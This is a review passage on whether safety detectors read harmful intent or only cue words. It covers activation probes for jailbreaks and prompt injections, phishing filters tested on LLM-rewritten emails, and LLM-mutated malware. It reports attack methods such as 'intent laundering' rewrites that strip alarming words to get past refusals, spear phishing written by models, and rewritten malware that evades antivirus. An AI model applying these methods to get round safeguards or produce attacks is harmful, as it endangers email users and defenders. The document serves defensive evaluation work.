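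In the example, labeling emails from the third month and adding them to the training data leaves the invariant methods with no useful feature. According to Kamath and colleagues, the only detectors that satisfy the invariance condition in the first two months are the goal-only detector and the one that scores every email 0. The third month rules out the goal-only detector. Invariant training can only discard unreliable features, so the defender would have to add a feature that the attackers have not changed, such as whether the claimed sender owns the sending domain.

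## Checking whether the detector reads intent or cue words

Defenders can easily misjudge what any feature measures. Most known attacks combine a harmful goal with alarming words, so a detector can score well by learning either one.

A detector that reads intent gives different results from one that reads cue words when an email's wording doesn't match its goal. The table shows the share of each of four kinds of email that an imaginary detector flags.

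| | Alarming wording | Calm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The original mailbox-upgrade email: 98% | The help-desk version: 60% |
| Harmless | A staff notice that quotes phishing phrases as a warning: 45% | An ordinary work email: 1% |

An ordinary test consists mostly of the first and last kinds, on which this detector looks excellent. Changing only the goal moves the flag rate by 53 or 59 percentage points, depending on the wording, and changing only the wording moves it by 38 or 44 points, depending on the goal. The detector therefore uses both, since one that used only intent would have the same rate across each row.

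Three checks can reveal this, although each result has more than one possible meaning.

| Check | What a bad result means | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Train on some datasets and test on a different one | The detector learned something peculiar to its training data, the new attacks are of an unfamiliar kind, or the threshold no longer fits | It learned something the datasets share, which may still be a cue |
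| Compare matched pairs that have the same goal but different cues | It depends on those cues, provided the rewritten attack does the same harm | It does not depend on those cues, but may depend on others |
| Test on harmless inputs full of alarming words | It treats the words as evidence of harm | The words alone don't set it off, but it may still miss calm attacks |

Most of the evidence concerns requests to language models. As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the request is harmful. Probes add very little computation to running the model, and the model may already represent the user's intent in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

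### Holding out whole datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several open models. The probes were right more than 98% of the time when the test and training requests came from the same datasets. The researchers then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful requests from one of two other datasets, and tested them on three new datasets.

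The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, but the detailed results show a much larger drop on harmful requests than on harmless ones. On Dolly, a dataset of harmless instructions, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests, it fell by 56 to 99 points, and some probes detected almost none of them. The probes were labelling most unfamiliar requests harmless, regardless of content.

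One possible reason is the form of the requests. ForbiddenQuestions, one of the two harmful training sets, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions. A probe could separate the two by distinguishing questions from instructions, and would then misclassify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless.

A badly placed threshold could produce the same figures. Suppose harmless requests score between 1 and 2, familiar harmful ones between 8 and 9, and unfamiliar harmful ones between 3 and 4. With a threshold of 5, the probe misses every unfamiliar attack, although all of them score higher than every harmless request. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 1 in this example.

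*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the AUC and still finds that probes do worse on datasets left out of training. Its 105,000 prompts come from 18 datasets and include everyday requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task). With ordinary cross-validation, a probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the gap may again come from differences in scale, because the lower figure pools scores from many separately trained probes.

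Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so identifying one of these datasets is enough to determine the label. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from its activations was right 96.6% of the time. This does not fully explain the gap in accuracy, which averaged 12.5 points on datasets with a substantial share of both classes. For single datasets with an official test set, the gap ranged from 1 to 25 points.

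To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that people can interpret more easily. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on every dataset, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

A feature whose weight drops from 2 to 0.2 when one of the datasets is left out has a retention of 0.1. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating attacks to indicating harmless prompts, or the reverse. The conference abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that 28% of the top features depended on particular datasets in this way, and the full paper gives 28% to 44%, depending on the model.

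Low retention does not prove that a feature is only a cue. For example, if only one dataset contains instructions hidden in emails, a feature that recognises them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even though it tracks a real attack. The measure is also strict because it takes the worst case over all datasets.

Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the samples, balancing the classes and removing the activation directions that identify a dataset. None closed the gap, much as invariant training often fails to beat ordinary training on images. The directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that indicate harm, so removing them may also remove some information about harm.

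### Matched pairs

Matched pairs isolate one difference, whereas held-out datasets differ from the training data in many ways at once. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent without changing the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, trained on the harmful originals and on ordinary harmless instructions, correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless.

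Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to reword the altered requests, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. They conclude that the sentence pattern had caused the false alarms. That is plausible, but probes in the earlier experiment classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, so almost any rewording might have reduced the false alarms. A better test would also reword the harmful originals and check whether the probes still flagged them.

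Two further results are weaker evidence than they appear. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right on 84% to 100% of requests from familiar datasets. This shows that wording is enough to separate these datasets, but the probes may have used something other than wording. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, and the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time. They infer that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But the models were asked about the original requests, not the altered ones that fooled the probes.

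In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) made the opposite kind of pairs, keeping the harmful goal and removing the alarming language. They measured how often language models complied, so their results concern the models' refusals, not a separate detector. The table gives the average attack success rate across ten models.

| Dataset | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
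| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

If the rewritten requests no longer sought the same harm, these figures wouldn't show that refusals depend on cues. Golchin and Wetter therefore had a language model judge each response against the original goal, and they counted an attack as successful only if the response was both unsafe and usable in the real world. Responses to the original requests only had to be unsafe, so the stricter scoring of the rewritten requests can't explain the increase.

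One weakness of this check is that GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the responses. Three human experts reviewed 100 responses, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5.1's in 90% of cases on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, at 82% on safety and 77% on practicality. GPT-5.1 also rated nearly all unsafe responses as practical, which makes high agreement on practicality easier to reach, and nobody tested whether the advice would work.

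Even so, the increase is too large for judging errors to explain easily. If a third of the successes on AdvBench were mistakes, the success rate would still be about 58%. The experiment can't show how much of the increase comes from the missing words, because the rewrites also moved the requests into fictional settings. Separating the two effects would require one set of rewrites that changes only the wording and another that changes only the setting.

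### Harmless inputs full of alarming words

The XSTest dataset includes harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to "kill" a running computer program. Probes trained by Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80% of these requests. A detector with that false positive rate would be a nuisance to programmers, and probably to doctors, chemists and crime novelists.

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a larger test for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email and banking software. A model wrote 12,536 records of agents at work. In some, an attacker's hidden instruction took control of the agent. In others, the agent noticed the instruction and ignored it. There are also 1,500 hard harmless cases, such as a colleague asking the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit department. The researchers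 counted how many records contained at least one of 26 suspicious terms, such as "transfer" and "audit", and how many showed the agent using an email address outside the user's contacts and their organisations.

| Type of record | Suspicious term | Outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | 23.9% | 10.0% |
| Hard harmless | 97.3% | 9.9% |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 94.7% | 7.9% |
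| Successful attack | 71.0% | 53.7% |

A detector that flagged every record with a suspicious term would catch 71% of the successful attacks but also flag 97% of the hard harmless cases. An outside address, a plausibility feature similar to PiMRef's check of the sender's domain, separates attacks from hard harmless cases much better than suspicious terms do. But almost half of the attacks don't contain one. The dataset also favours this feature, because the researchers instructed the model to keep recipients in the hard harmless cases inside the organisation.

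Pinjari and Saint-Germain also trained a simple classifier on six features, including the outside addresses and the suspicious terms. It caught 55% of the attacks and flagged 12% of the hard harmless cases. It caught 88% of the attacks in which the agent obeyed the attacker to the end, but only 8% of those in which the agent took one or two harmful steps and then recovered.

The study also casts doubt on whether asking a language model directly is enough to identify intent. The model that wrote the records later reviewed them and rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard harmless cases. Its stated reasons were that the content was suspicious and that harmless steps should have been labeled malicious. Human auditors checked 1,200 records, including 200 hard harmless cases, and found 99.6% of the labels correct. However, the rejection rate is not quite a false positive rate, because the model was judging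 the quality of each record. It also rejected 96% of the records in which the attacker took full control, often because it judged the attack unrealistic.

Hard cases can also contain cues that reveal their label. Three quarters of those in *AgentDrift* mention $5,000, and 29% of the hidden instructions name an address at the same invented domain. A detector trained on these records could pass the check by learning that $5,000 means "harmless". Pinjari and Saint-Germain could classify 86% of the test records correctly by looking up only the user's name, company and contacts in the training data. A defender should therefore take the hard cases from a different source than the training data. The 97.3% figure likewise reflects what the researchers asked the model to write, so it doesn't measure how often such words appear in real work.

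### Evidence that activations do carry intent

Other studies report better results for probes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca to find a direction in a model's activations that separates the two. A request's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Across 12 small models, the average AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98 on harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, neither of which was used in training. It was at the upper end of that range when the harmless requests came from XSTest, where they are worded to resemble unsafe ones, so alarming words alone did not account for the scores.

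This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but they recorded verdicts at a fixed threshold, while Llorente-Saguer measured how well the scores rank requests. Fomin's results fit this explanation. When HarmBench was the held-out dataset, the main probe correctly classified only 43% of its prompts. The training data also differed. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist of instructions, so a probe can't separate them by spotting questions.

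AdvBench and Alpaca also differed in punctuation. Every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this and removed the punctuation before training. This is a good reason to try a trivial classifier on any dataset before concluding that a sophisticated one detects intent.

A detector can also have a high AUC but miss many harmful requests at a low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught 79.7% of harmful requests on average. For one model family, Llorente-Saguer applied the direction found before safety training to the safety-trained version. The AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.92, but the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 75% to 17.5%.

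HarmBench and JailbreakBench are also not fully independent of AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter list JailbreakBench among the datasets derived from AdvBench and HarmBench, and they found the same kinds of overt phrasing throughout AdvBench and HarmBench. The test also lacks calm attacks, the second kind of email in the opening table. None of these studies ran a probe on the rewrites from *Intent Laundering*.

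Such a probe might do better than the models' refusals did. Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the models that other people had modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.003. A model can carry a usable signal of harm and still comply, so the high success rates against refusals don't prove that a probe would miss the same requests. But the signal may not be a single representation of intent. Two ways of summarising the same activations produced directions about 73 degrees apart, and both worked well.

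He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, set out to reduce false alarms in conversations between experts. Biologists discussing a dangerous pathogen use many of the same words as someone trying to make a weapon. Earlier probes scored each token (a word or piece of a word), and a few high scores often decided the verdict. The new probe averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and, during training, bases its verdict on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. Training also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations.

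At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe's detection rate was 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes. The chemical weapons test is especially informative because the training conversations came from a language model, the test attacks came from people trying to break an AI company's safeguards, and the harmless examples included technical chemistry questions. In that test, the new probe beat its closest predecessor by 1.6 to 7.9 points, depending on the model, on a version of the AUC that emphasises low false positive rates. On more general high-stakes conversations, the gain was about 1 point or less.

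The design doesn't strictly require several independent pieces of evidence. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one token with an extreme score raises 16 of them, more than the eight that count. Averaging reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

He and colleagues also tested the probe on models fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers. The probe reached an AUC of 98.85%, even though it was trained on the original models. This is close to a matched-pair test, since the cipher changes nearly every character but preserves the request's meaning. The result rules out dependence on spelling but not on alarming vocabulary, because a model that can decipher the message may represent the dangerous words internally much as if they had appeared in plain text.

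In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) find a harm direction for each layer of the model and track a request's score from layer to layer. Scores for harmful requests tend to rise steadily, while those for harmless requests stay flat or fluctuate. Their detector, HERALD, summarises each request's scores in seven numbers, including the final score and the layer at which the score first becomes high.

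Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested it on seven others. Its F1 score was 92 to 98 out of 100 on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, depending on the model, but only 63 to 75 on ToxicChat and 68 to 73 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. They suggest that the weaker results come from harms that depend on context and from styles rare in the training data. If so, HERALD works best when the harm is explicit.

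In a control experiment that replaced the learned harm directions with random ones, the average F1 was still between 77 and 80, compared with 86 to 89 for the learned directions on the same three models. Much of the performance therefore doesn't depend on having found a direction for harm. The shape of the curve also adds less than the theory suggests. On the best model, the final value alone gave an average F1 of 87.8, and all seven numbers together gave 89.3.

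### How the held-out tests compare

The five probe studies used different data and different measures, so their scores do not form a ranking.

| Study | Training data | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and one harmful dataset | Three other datasets | Caught 0% to 43% of harmful requests |
| Fomin | All datasets but one | The missing dataset, each in turn | AUC of 0.912, down from 0.996 |
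| Llorente-Saguer | 200 requests from AdvBench and Alpaca | HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest | AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 |
| He and colleagues, chemical test | Conversations written by a model | Human attacks and harmless technical questions | 1.6 to 7.9 points better than the closest earlier probe |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | WildGuardMix | Seven other datasets | F1 from 63 to over 99 |

Fomin's test is the broadest because it treats each dataset in turn as the unfamiliar one. The chemical test is closer to real use because it includes attacks by people and harmless questions that share the attackers' vocabulary. Llorente-Saguer provides the best evidence that a probe can handle alarming words in harmless requests, but only for short, single requests in English.

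None of these results comes from an attacker adapting to the probe under test. The attacks that He and colleagues used were designed to defeat earlier safeguards. Fomin describes the held-out test as a measure of static change, and Llorente-Saguer names adversarial inputs as the most likely weak point. Mohammad and Bayazıt came closest to attacking their own detector, HERALD, when they added harmless text to the end of jailbreak prompts. Adding 200 tokens lowered HERALD's F1 from 86.3 to 81.5 on one model. But they used the same kind of padding for every prompt and did not use HERALD's scores to make the padding more effective.

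## Testing on attacks rewritten by a language model

Mohammad and Bayazıt added the same padding to every jailbreak prompt, which is a simple kind of fixed rewriting. A language model can make much larger changes, such as giving a phishing email new wording and a new tone, or writing a new program that does the same damage as an old one. The rewriter still gets no feedback from the detector, so these tests measure only how well the detector handles varied attacks.

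### What a fair test needs

The test should use the same source attacks before and after rewriting, since old phishing from one archive and machine-written phishing from another may also differ in topic, length and date. Researchers should try several rewriting methods and models, because a detector may handle one and fail on another. They also have to check that each rewrite still works as an attack, because an email that no longer contains a request will naturally get past a detector.

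Harmless inputs need the same rewriting, but researchers often skip this step. Suppose all the machine-written emails in a detector's training data were phishing, so the detector learned to recognise machine writing. Its results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Original wording | Rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing flagged | 90% | 95% |
| Harmless email flagged | 1% | 40% |

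In a test that rewrote only the phishing emails, the detector would appear to have improved, but it would be unusable in an office where people draft their email with a language model.

Afane and colleagues added machine-written phishing to the training data of three simple classifiers. Accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 10% to 13%, and the best classifier reached 94.4%. Because the test set contained only phishing, this gain could equally mean that the classifiers learned better signs of phishing or that they learned to recognize a language model's prose.

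All versions of one email also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) examined DataPhish 2025, which contains 3,075 emails written by people and three language-model rewrites of each. After a random split, 96% of the test emails had another version in the training data. A detector that looks for similar known phishing caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version there and 82.1% of those that didn't, although only 89 test emails of any kind lacked one.

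### Three ways of rewriting the same phishing

Chen and colleagues benchmarked ten detectors without retraining them, and nine scored lower on machine-written text than on human-written text. SecureNet, the best of the ten on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Phishing Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

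These scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, or MCCs. Let TP be the number of attacks flagged, FN the attacks missed, FP the harmless messages flagged and TN the harmless messages let through. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose a detector flags 77 of 100 phishing emails and 20 of 100 harmless ones. Its MCC is 0.57. If attackers rewrite their emails and the detector now flags only 21 of them, while still flagging 20 of the harmless ones, its MCC falls to 0.01 because it is almost as likely to flag a harmless email as a phishing one.

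The comparison of rewriting methods on the same 1,600 phishing messages is the better evidence. The table gives the MCC for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Mostly synonyms | Fairly free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

MCC depends on the harmless messages as well as the phishing, but the verdicts on the phishing messages alone also differed significantly between rewriting methods. SpamAssassin, the oldest and most conventional filter in the table, did better on the free rewrites, so testing with a single rewriting method can give a misleading ranking of detectors.

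ScamLLM's collapse is only weak evidence about detectors designed to identify the intent of emails. Chen and colleagues classify ScamLLM as a tool for screening intent, but its designers built it to screen the prompts that people send to a language model, so that a service can refuse to write phishing. Finished emails are a different kind of input, so the result is a good reason not to use ScamLLM as an email filter.

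SecureNet and PhishingV3 were at least tested on the task they were built for. As mentioned earlier, both tended to miss freely rewritten messages that lacked the usual phrases about logins and accounts. In the messages they missed, phrases asking the reader to submit information were also 32 to 39 percentage points less common, and phrases expressing urgency were about 15 points less common. Both detectors therefore seem to depend on the typical vocabulary of a phishing request.

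The messages that SecureNet missed scored higher for scarcity, the persuasion technique of suggesting that time or supply is running out, even though they contained fewer explicitly urgent phrases. A language model can apparently keep the pressure on the reader while removing the words that usually signal it.

### Different models, different phishing

Chen and colleagues also had six language models write phishing messages with the same prompts and procedure. SecureNet's MCC ranged from 0.19 on Claude's messages to 0.64 on Llama's. The models also phrased the request differently. An explicit instruction to visit a page appeared in 37% of GPT's messages and 84% of Gemini's. The models wrote new messages rather than rewriting a common source, so the content may have differed as well as the wording.

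The results on the messages by DeepSeek show that the detection rate alone is not enough to judge a classifier. SecureNet caught 7.4% of these messages, while XGBoost, a classifier based on writing style, caught 87.8%, yet both had an MCC of about 0.20. If the test contained equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails, those figures imply that SecureNet flagged almost none of the harmless emails and XGBoost flagged about 72% of them.

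### When honest email becomes persuasive too

The pairs of persuasion techniques that Chen and colleagues scored, described earlier, hardly separated phishing from harmless messages once language models wrote both. This weakens the case that detectors that look for persuasion withstand rewriting better than detectors that look for particular words. That case seems plausible because an attacker who wants a password must give the reader some reason to hand it over.

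The rank-biserial correlation measures the separation as the chance that a random phishing email scores higher than a random harmless one, minus the chance that it scores lower. In human-written text, the correlation was between 0.11 and 0.30 for the reported pairs. At 0.30, ignoring ties, the phishing email scores higher about 65% of the time. In machine-written text, the largest positive value was 0.04, which corresponds to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

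To find out why, they compared the change in each class. For a given pair, let δ_P be the median score in machine-written phishing minus the median in human-written phishing, and let δ_B be the same difference for harmless messages. The change specific to phishing is

κ = δ_P − δ_B.

The score for liking, meaning an appeal to friendliness or rapport, rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in harmless messages, so κ was −0.11. The score for authority combined with reciprocity, the sense of owing a favour, rose by 0.17 in phishing and by 0.27 in harmless messages. Phishing kept its persuasive cues, but harmless messages gained more. Differences between the collections may explain part of this, but legitimate senders also use the same assistants to polish messages such as a supplier's reminder or a charity's appeal.

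This complicates the encouraging result from Nahmias and colleagues, whose question-based detector caught 96% of machine-written spear phishing. Once honest senders use language models too, a question about whether an email conveys urgency may get a "yes" for more of their emails. A question about whether the link looks suspicious should be less affected. A fair test would rewrite the harmless emails with the same system as the attacks and report results for the two kinds of question separately.

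Attackers can also spread persuasion over a conversation. In machine-generated scam phone calls, Chen and colleagues found that the score for reciprocity rose from 0.24 in the scammer's first malicious turn to 0.61 in the sixth, as the caller began offering help. A detector given only the opening may miss a cue that appears later.

### A test in which rewriting made little difference

Hakim and colleagues used DataPhish for a test that meets most of the conditions for fairness. DataPhish includes rewritten versions of both phishing and harmless email, and they kept all versions of an email in the same split. They trained detectors on emails written by people and tested them on machine-written versions of other emails. Rewriting did not reduce the recall of the trained detectors, including one based only on word frequencies, and no detector flagged much more than its target of 1% of harmless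 email.

Changing the source of the harmless email caused a much larger problem. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless messages in an older public archive, but at those thresholds the trained detectors flagged 20% to 23% of the harmless email in DataPhish. They still ranked phishing above harmless messages well, but the thresholds didn't suit the new data. Someone comparing an old archive with recent machine-written email could easily attribute this failure to rewriting, which is another reason for caution about the nine detectors that did worse in the benchmark.

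CyberCane, Hakim and colleagues' proposed detector, scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing. In the same test, it flagged 5.4% of harmless email and caught 86.4% of phishing. Similarity to past attacks is not an intent-level feature, yet it held up better than a boundary learned from both phishing and harmless email, because harmless email affects only CyberCane's threshold, not its scores.

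These results seem to conflict with the drops that Afane and colleagues measured. The purpose of the rewriting may explain the difference, since they set out to produce emails that would pass phishing detectors. Ordinary paraphrasing isn't meant to remove the phrases that filters detect, so a detector that withstands it may still fail against a rewriter who knows in general how filters work.

### Language models as detectors

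Afane and colleagues tested language models, commercial filters and word-based classifiers on the same emails, so their experiment is unusually useful for the relative claim. The table covers 400 "Nigerian money" scam emails, before and after GPT-4o rewrote them using three examples, and 400 harmless emails that stayed the same. The paper's tables appear to swap two column labels, which distorts the printed recall, so the detection rates here are the number of scam emails caught divided by 400.

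| Detector | Original scams caught | Rewritten scams caught | Harmless email flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Support vector machine | 97.5% | 79.5% | 5.3% |
| Gmail | 99.0% | 87.3% | 3.3% |
| Proofpoint | 99.8% | 94.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 91.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.0% | 91.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini | 96.5% | 77.8% | 4.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost 7 to 9 percentage points, about half as much as the two word-based classifiers, and flagged fewer harmless emails, which supports the relative claim. But Gemini lost almost 19 points, more than any other detector in the table, and Proofpoint, a commercial filter, lost the least. Whether reading emails with a language model helped therefore depended on the model.

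Llama 3's explanations suggest what went wrong in some cases. It called one email phishing because the sender created panic about a nearly full mailbox. After the rewrite, it called the same request a genuine notification "without creating a sense of urgency". In another rewritten email, it noted that the sender's address did not look official but still judged the message legitimate. Although a model's stated reasons are not always its real ones, these verdicts are what one would expect if Llama 3 treated urgency as essential to phishing and the sender's identity as a minor detail.

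Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, tested two models on newly written attacks. They sent some of these attacks to volunteers, which gave them better evidence than most studies have that the attacks worked. The fully automated emails got 54% of their recipients to click the link, the same share as emails written by human experts and far more than the 12% for generic spam. A click doesn't show that the recipient would have given up a password, but it measures an attack's success more directly than a judge's opinion does.

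| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, sent to volunteers | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| Written by five models for invented targets | 250 | 2% to 50%, depending on the writer | 100% |
| Phishing from public databases | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |

Both models answered the same question, rating how suspicious each email was from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not have helped GPT-4o, because it gave the legitimate emails an average score of 22 and the phishing written by Claude an average of 24. Claude's scores averaged 15 for the legitimate emails and at least 76 for every type of phishing.

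Claude's perfect record on legitimate email is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because it covers only 18 emails. A detector that flagged 15% of legitimate email would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 18. Both models also date from 2024, so their scores matter less now than the gap between two leading models of the same generation.

When Claude explained its suspicions, it often mentioned the sender's address, and the researchers had sent their emails from their own domain. Claude may therefore have succeeded partly by checking whether the sender was plausible, a check that rewording the text could not defeat. In a smaller trial with five models, Heiding and colleagues found that asking for an email's intention worked significantly worse than asking whether it was suspicious. A model can correctly report that the sender wants the reader to apply for a research project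 without checking whether the project exists.

The threshold can also cause a model to miss phishing. Hakim and colleagues set a language model's threshold on older email and then applied it to DataPhish, where the model flagged 0.7% of harmless messages but caught only 56% of the phishing.

### Two hundred working versions of one program

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a data-stealing program in four modules. One finds files, one encrypts them, one sends them to a server, and the fourth connects the other three. The researchers collected 100 working programs by describing only the task, and 100 more by also asking the model to depart from its earlier versions. They ran each program from start to finish in an isolated system and counted it as working only if the files it sent, once decrypted, matched the originals byte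 for byte.

They then measured how different the programs were in three ways:

- **Structure.** A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. The tree edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one tree into another, here divided by the size of the larger tree. If the larger tree has 500 nodes and the conversion takes 215 edits, the distance is 0.43, which was the average for the encryption module when the model was asked for variety.
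- **Meaning.** A second model turned each module into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture what the code does.
- **Text.** The researchers looked for signatures, meaning sequences of one to ten code tokens, that appeared in as many versions as possible.

Structural comparison mostly failed to group the varied programs. The clustering algorithm forms a cluster where several programs lie close together and labels the rest as noise. For three of the four modules, it labelled 88% to 93% of the versions as noise. For the fourth, which sends files, nearly every version fell into one of two clusters according to its network protocol. With the embeddings, the algorithm found a single cluster for three of the four modules.

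Signature matching, the most old-fashioned method, did best. One signature caught all 100 versions of the sending module, another caught all 100 of the connecting module, and no module needed more than three. If these results applied to malware in general, they would contradict the argument that patterns fail first when attackers adapt.

The signatures probably don't stay invariant when attackers adapt, because they came from parts of the code that the experiment had fixed. The modules had to work with one another and with the test programs, so the researchers specified file names, function names and the order of the inputs. A version that changed these would have failed its tests, and the researchers would have discarded it. Hortea and colleagues describe the model as treating the connections between modules as immutable, but the specifications left it little room to change them. They point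 out that an attacker could avoid fixed connections by having the model write one undivided program. Even with separate modules, an attacker could choose new names for each victim.

The signature results also lack a false positive rate, because the researchers did not run the signatures on harmless programs. They did exclude sequences made up entirely of the programming language's own vocabulary, which removes the most obvious false alarms.

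### Is a single cluster bad for defenders?

If all 100 versions lie close together, a defender who has found one may be able to recognise the other 99, as one would hope from a feature that tracks what a program does. Hortea and colleagues instead interpret the single cluster as a success for the attacker, because the embeddings don't separate the variants. That would matter to an analyst who wanted to know which version had infected which computer, but a detector doesn't need to make that distinction.

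The experiment did not include harmless programs, so it does not show whether the single malware cluster would help defenders. A backup tool also searches folders, encrypts files and sends them to a server. The cluster would help if backup tools fell outside it, but otherwise the embedding would be invariant without separating them from malware.

Hortea and colleagues assigned the label "one cluster" when no setting of the algorithm produced at least two groups, so the label also doesn't mean that the versions were nearly identical. Without harmless code for comparison, we can't tell whether the average distance of 0.11 between varied encryption modules is small.

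The fixed interfaces may also have influenced the embeddings. The encryption modules used different algorithms but offered the same functions to the rest of the program. Their embeddings may have clustered because the modules shared a purpose, or only because they shared function names. Researchers could test this by giving the functions different names in each version and measuring the distances again. If the cluster broke up, it had depended on the shared names.

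The study also can't show whether a detector that watches programs run would have caught all 200, because the researchers limited the study to static analysis, which examines code without running it. All 200 programs encrypted files and sent them away, but only because the researchers excluded any that didn't.

### Variants that stop working

In *LLMalMorph* (2025), researchers took the source code of ten real Windows malware programs, had a language model rewrite one function after another, and fixed by hand whatever prevented the result from compiling. They submitted the resulting 618 variants to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. Fewer engines flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases (73%).

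Many of those variants no longer behaved like the original. To check, the researchers recorded each program's calls to Windows functions and calculated

similarity = (length of the longest series of the original's calls that the variant makes in the same order) / (number of calls the original makes).

If the original makes 200 calls and the variant makes 194 of them in the same order, even if it makes other calls in between, the similarity is 0.97. The researchers counted behaviour as preserved when the similarity was 0.96 or above. The table shows five of the ten programs.

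| Malware | Engines that flagged the original | Average for the variants | Less-detected variants that kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |

Across all ten programs, the last figure ranged from 20% to 86%, and it was below 50% for five of them. An evasion rate that counts every variant can therefore be badly inflated, because an antivirus engine makes no mistake when it ignores a copy of Conti that can't encrypt anything.

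The similarity measure can misjudge whether a variant still works. One of the rewriting strategies replaces Windows functions with alternatives, so a variant could do the same damage through different calls and fail the check. Another variant could pass with 97% of its calls but lack the one needed to do the damage. Running the malware on test files and checking the damage, as Hortea and colleagues did with their own program, is more reliable.

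The highest success rates against a machine-learning detector came from two programs whose variants often lost their original behaviour. One strategy got 91% of the Babuk variants past the detector, and another got 89% of the Fungus variants past it. Among the variants of these two programs that antivirus engines detected less often, fewer than a third kept their behaviour. *LLMalMorph* does not report how many of the variants that evaded the machine-learning detector still worked, which a defender would need to know.

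### What cheap variants buy

A working version of the program by Hortea and colleagues cost an average of $0.41 when they described only the task and $0.73 when they asked for variety. Both figures use the discounted rate for repeated prompt text. The variants in *LLMalMorph* needed an average of 1.3 minutes of an expert's time. Heiding and colleagues spent about four cents in model fees on each personalised phishing email, including the research on the recipient. The same work took them about 34 minutes per target by hand.

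At these prices an attacker can afford to fail often. If a detector catches each version with probability d, and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of k versions gets through is

1 − d^k.

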